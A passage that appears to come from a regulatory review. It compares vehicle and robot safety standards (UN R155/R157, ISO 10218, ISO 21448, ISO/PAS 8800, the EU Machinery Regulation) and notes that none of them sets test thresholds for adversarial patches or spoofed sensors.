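| UN Regulation 155 (2021) | Security of cars, vans, lorries and buses | A certified process for managing threats, applied to each vehicle type | Covers sensor tampering in general, but no specific test |
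| UN Regulation 157 (2021) | Automated lane keeping on motorways | Avoidance of foreseeable and preventable collisions | Left to Regulation 155 |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots | Safe stops and limits on hazards such as excessive speed or force | Security of safety functions, but no specific test |
| EU Machinery Regulation (2023) | Machines sold in the EU, including robots | Safe design, with an outside assessment for some learned safety components | Covers foreseeable malicious interference, but no specific test |

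ISO 21448 applies to most of the cases above. It requires makers to look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or heavy smoke, that can make a working system behave dangerously. The maker must show that the risk from known conditions is acceptable and that it has tested enough to make dangerous unknown ones unlikely. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, which would include a driver who trusts the car too much and stops watching the road. ISO/PAS 8800 applies this approach to AI components. The maker of a learned smoke detector would have to justify the choice of training images and show how the detector performs on smoke that was not in them.

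UN Regulation 157 covers only one driving function. The 2025 draft of a broader UN regulation on automated driving requires a safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitoring after release. Monitoring matters because the school-bus fault came from an update to cars already in service.

ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, is mainly meant to prevent injuries. A robot arm with a brittle policy could meet it if separate safety functions reliably limit the arm's speed and force or stop it when someone comes too close. The arm may still make mistakes in its task, such as putting the wrong object in a basket, so a buyer who needs the task done correctly would have to test the success rate separately.

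The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 under the text adopted in 2023. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. It also requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. It is open to interpretation whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose parameters stay fixed after sale.

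None of the documents in the table sets a pass mark for adversarial patches or spoofed sensor signals. A maker could include both in its threat analysis, but would itself have to choose the attacks, the number of trials and the acceptable failure rate. Two makers could therefore both comply even if one tested only a few old patches and the other tested against an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it.
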